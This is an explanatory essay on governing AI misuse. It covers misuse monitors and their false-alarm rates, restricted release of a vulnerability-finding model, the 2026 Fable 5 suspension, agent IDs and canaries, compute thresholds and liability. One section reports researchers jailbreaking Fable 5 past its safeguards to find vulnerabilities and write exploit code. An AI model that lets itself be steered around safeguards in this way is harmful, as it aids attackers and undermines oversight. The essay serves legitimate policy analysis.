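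How much this matters depends on how rare offenders are. Suppose one user in 100,000, or 12,000 people, is planning something seriously harmful, and the monitor catches 90% of them. Fewer than one flag in 100 is then correct. The table also shows the effect of a second check on flagged users that clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 90% of the offenders.

| | One monitor | With a second check |
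|---|---|---|
| Offenders flagged each week | 10,800 | 9,720 |
| Harmless users flagged each week | 1.2 million | 12,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 45% |
| Full-time reviewers, at five minutes a flag | about 2,500 | about 45 |

At $60 an hour, reviewing the flags from one monitor would cost about $6 million a week. The second check makes human review affordable, but the calculation assumes that its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. In practice, the two systems will often misclassify the same requests, so the real improvement would be smaller.

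False alarms also accumulate over time. If they were spread randomly, a weekly rate of 0.1% would flag about 5% of harmless users, or 61 million people, at least once a year. The actual number is probably lower, because security engineers and chemists are likely to trigger the classifiers repeatedly, while most people never do.

The response to a flag can matter as much as the error rate. Passing an innocent user's question to a weaker model does little harm, so a company can do it automatically and often. Closing an account or calling the police can do real damage, so these steps need much better evidence and usually a person's judgement.

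Monitoring also requires companies to keep records, because some misuse is visible only as a pattern over time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model, partly to study and fix jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing safeguards). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns customers that safety monitoring and potential government access to their data are now closely linked.

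### Giving a model to defenders first

A company can also control access by deciding who gets a model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of large technology companies and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software, but had no plans to release it to the public. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

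The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. The bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to confirming them, reporting them and getting them fixed. At two hours each, 10,000 flaws would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such abilities to defend themselves. About 200 had access, which is at most about 0.1% of that number. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

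In the same announcement, Anthropic said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. A week later, on 9 June, it released Fable 5 to the public with its strongest safeguards yet. Defenders therefore had a nine-week head start. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share one underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, some of which Anthropic lifts for approved cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies.

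Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. This lets Anthropic loosen the classifiers only for people it has vetted. It also means a small organisation has to know about the scheme, apply and qualify before it gets the same help as a large one.

Anthropic has since become more cautious about general releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote on 30 November that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the first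 stage of building a model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, says the pretraining delay is meant mainly to protect the next model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment.

The pause keeps new abilities from the public, but people who already use Fable 5.2 lose nothing. It also applies to only one company. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so a customer who wants something newer can switch to another company.

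### The suspension of Fable 5

An export order covering Fable 5 came three days after the model's release. Anthropic says it received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. The order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off every Fable 5 user. The order also covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic suspended. Its other models stayed available.

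The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If those findings are right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

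Anthropic is the source for most of this account and had an interest in playing down the finding. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report and agreed that the government's response seemed out of proportion, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But she received the report from Anthropic. The government hasn't published a technical case that outsiders could compare with the company's.

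On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after nearly 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often.

Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed.

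The episode shows how quickly a government can stop a model that runs on a company's computers, but also that it can't block only certain users without identity checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company that could verify nationality might have kept serving Americans, but it would have had to check every user's documents first.

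### Rented hardware and home computers

When someone runs an open-weight model on rented hardware, no AI company sees the prompts. The company renting out the hardware knows who is paying, how many chips they use and for how long. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest that such companies could help oversee large deployments that no AI company runs.

The size of a customer's order is the most useful signal available to companies that rent out AI chips, but it works poorly for detecting small-scale misuse. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for weeks, which is hard to hide from the company that owns them. Running a large open-weight model takes only a handful of chips, so an offender's order looks like any small business's. The company could examine what its customers' programs are doing, but many customers rent from it because it promises not to.

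Verifying customers' identities, as banks do, would still help after an attack. If investigators traced the attack to a rented machine, they could learn who had paid for the machine, and the company renting it out could shut it down. Internet scans like Infrawatch's can also flag suspicious machines, but hosting companies would have to rule out legitimate testers before shutting any down. Verification would also have to be common across countries, or offenders would rent from a company that didn't require it.

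When a model runs on a person's own computer, there is no account to close, no company receives the prompts, and the owner can remove any classifier. In November, Willison (2026) described using Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, on a laptop. If such a model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can stop offering the download but can't delete existing copies.

Since home models trail the best closed ones, restricting closed models keeps a new ability off home computers for a while. An agent running on a home computer also has to use the internet to do much harm, so internet providers, websites and victims have some chance of noticing it.

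### Websites that ask agents to identify themselves

A website's operator sees only what an agent does on that site, but it can refuse a payment or block an account before any harm occurs. To do this well, the operator needs to know whether a visitor is an agent and who is responsible for it.

Chan, Wei and colleagues propose agent IDs, which identify a particular running agent and can carry other information, such as proof that an outside body has certified the agent's safeguards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends separate IDs for individual agents. If ten copies of one model are working on an account and one makes a fraudulent payment, an ID for each copy, combined with a log of its actions, reveals which one made it, while an ID for the model does not.

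Websites could also give agents a separate entrance, which Chan, Wei and colleagues call an agent channel. A travel site could, for example, limit agents to 100 bookings an hour or close the channel during an attack without affecting human users.

Agent IDs are useful only if many websites recognise them, and offenders have no reason to use them. Websites can give people a reason to identify their agents by letting identified agents do more. If a bank accepts large transfers only from agents linked to a verified customer, an anonymous agent can still read the bank's public pages but can't move much money. This approach is weakest against an agent that operates an ordinary browser and looks like a person. To exclude it, a website might have to ask everyone to prove they are human, which would burden people who have never used an agent.

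*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unidentified agents. An investigator places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent sends what it reads to its model, so the company running the model can search its traffic for the canary and find the account. In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to defeat them. A second kind, which carries the signal in the meaning of the text, withstood deliberate attacks. Agents don't have to be registered in advance, but the company must cooperate, and the method can't trace a model that someone runs at home.

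### Rules triggered by training compute

Much of the law on advanced AI applies only to models that took a large amount of computation to train. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing thresholds and found none that creates obligations based on inference, the computation a model uses when it runs.

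Training compute thresholds appeal to regulators because developers can estimate a model's training compute before building it, and only a few companies can afford enough compute to cross them. But McFadyen and colleagues found that a model can often do more when allowed more tokens. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this threatens the whole approach, because spending heavily on running a model below the threshold could make it as capable as one above it.

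Adding inference to the total wouldn't solve the problem, because enough extra inference to make a real difference to the result could still be too small to notice in the total. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so one that uses 100 billion parameters per token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A ten-million-token attempt at a hard problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, one five-millionth of the EU threshold.

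Counting everyone's use together would measure popularity instead. The same model would reach 10²⁵ operations after 50 trillion tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna handled close to 12 trillion tokens in a month on OpenRouter alone. With that much traffic, the same model would reach that threshold in just over four months, regardless of what people used it for.

Ord acknowledges that many ways of spending more at the time of use eventually stop helping, and that a model of GPT-4's ability might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase. Later results from McFadyen and colleagues support this, since older models generally gained less from a large budget.

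Distillation may be the larger gap. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that distillation lets smaller models keep much of the performance of larger ones, so the size of a model's own training run can be a poor guide to what it can do. More efficient training has a similar effect. As a result, models below a fixed threshold gradually gain abilities that once required a training run above it.

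Ord suggests that adding a second, lower threshold might keep compute thresholds workable. The EU can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its capabilities. *Beyond Training* concludes that thresholds are still useful for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny. They can't govern how people use a model afterwards, and they were never a way to monitor individual users.

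Testing AI systems directly avoids using compute as a stand-in for ability. US states have led on AI regulation so far, as Lotz notes, and Congress is debating whether a federal law should override theirs. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted the order to go further and require testing for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic and several other companies have since signed an agreement with Trump to police their own models.

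Amodei went beyond that agreement in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, and limits on the pace of development. Such a law would control what companies build and release, but it would do little about an offender using a model already on sale.

### Who is liable

Liability law makes someone pay for harm after it occurs, and the prospect of paying gives people a reason to be careful. The person who uses an agent to steal or defraud is the obvious person to hold responsible, but a court needs to know who they are. The need to identify them is the main legal argument for identity binding and logs.

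Lawsuits also have limited power to deter users. If someone with $50,000 in savings causes $5 million of damage, a court can order full payment, but the victims will recover at most 1% of their losses. A user who is careless rather than criminal therefore has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first $50,000.

Developers can afford to pay more, and they can prevent some harm by improving their safeguards. Amodei argues that they should be liable when their failure to take reasonable care causes harm, with responsibility divided according to fault. He also thinks following AI safety law shouldn't protect a company from being sued, as quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei and thezvi both want regulation as well, since the threat of lawsuits isn't enough by itself.

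Fault is hard to judge when no safeguard is perfect. If a monitor catches 99% of harmful requests, the company was not necessarily careless to miss the other 1%. A court would have to ask how much better monitoring would have cost and how much harmless work it would have blocked.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim for harm from a defect without proving that the maker was careless. It doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which leaves out some downloadable models. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

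Organisations that deploy agents can partly settle in advance who is responsible for what the agents do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends assigning responsibility to particular roles, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its actions, instead of looking for a single culprit afterwards. In a one-person business, the same person chooses the agent, approves its work and answers to the customer.

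### The dispute over wide access

People who want tighter restrictions worry most about misuse and about model releases that can't be undone. Agents can already cheaply carry out attacks that once required a skilled person, and criminals are using them. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a classifier or switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June, but it permanently loses both options if it publishes the parameters.

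Those who want wider access reply that restrictions don't last. Anthropic expected rivals to catch up with Mythos within a year, and the best open-weight models are only months behind. When attackers get a comparable model, every organisation that wasn't given access will have had less chance to prepare than those that were.

The best answer to this is that a few months can matter a great deal. Glasswing's partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, and once a flaw is fixed, later attackers can't use it against updated software. Other organisations also run much of that software, so they benefit without access to the model. But they are protected only if they install the updates, and many small organisations are slow to do so.

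Supporters of wide access also argue that defence needs many people. Independent researchers and volunteer maintainers find flaws that large companies overlook, and classifiers block some of their legitimate work. Fortune (2026) reports that within hours of Fable 5's release, AI researchers, developers and policy experts were objecting to restrictions disclosed in one paragraph of its 319-page safety document. Companies can reply that vetted access solves much of this, since researchers who qualify can use the model with fewer restrictions. But vetting that takes months or accepts only well-known organisations leaves out many of the people it is meant to help.

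The privacy objection to monitoring is that it collects information about everyone to find very few offenders. In the example above, 99,999 of every 100,000 users have done nothing wrong. Companies can answer that software does most of the checking, that they delete records after a fixed period, and that customers with sensitive work can run an open model themselves. The last answer works only if open models remain available, so this defense of monitoring depends partly on models that companies can't monitor.

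The third objection is that whoever controls the best models decides which organisations can protect themselves and what everyone else may ask the models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, criticised Amodei's proposals on these grounds. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also thinks that rules suited to companies with large legal teams would help those companies shut out competitors.

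June's events give this worry some support. A single order, issued without published evidence, removed a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but it complained that this process wasn't transparent or fair. Defenders of restriction can reply that unrestricted release also concentrates power, because the people with the most computing power and the fewest scruples gain the most from it. They can also limit the power they ask for through published criteria, independent testing, time limits and a right of appeal.

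The two sides disagree partly about which mistake is worse. If a company withholds a model for too long, some organisations may suffer attacks that the model would have helped to prevent, but the company can still release it later. If it publishes dangerous parameters too early, it can't correct the mistake. This is a strong reason to delay publishing the parameters of a model with a dangerous new ability until defenders have had time to use it, but a much weaker reason to keep restricting an ability that attackers can already download.
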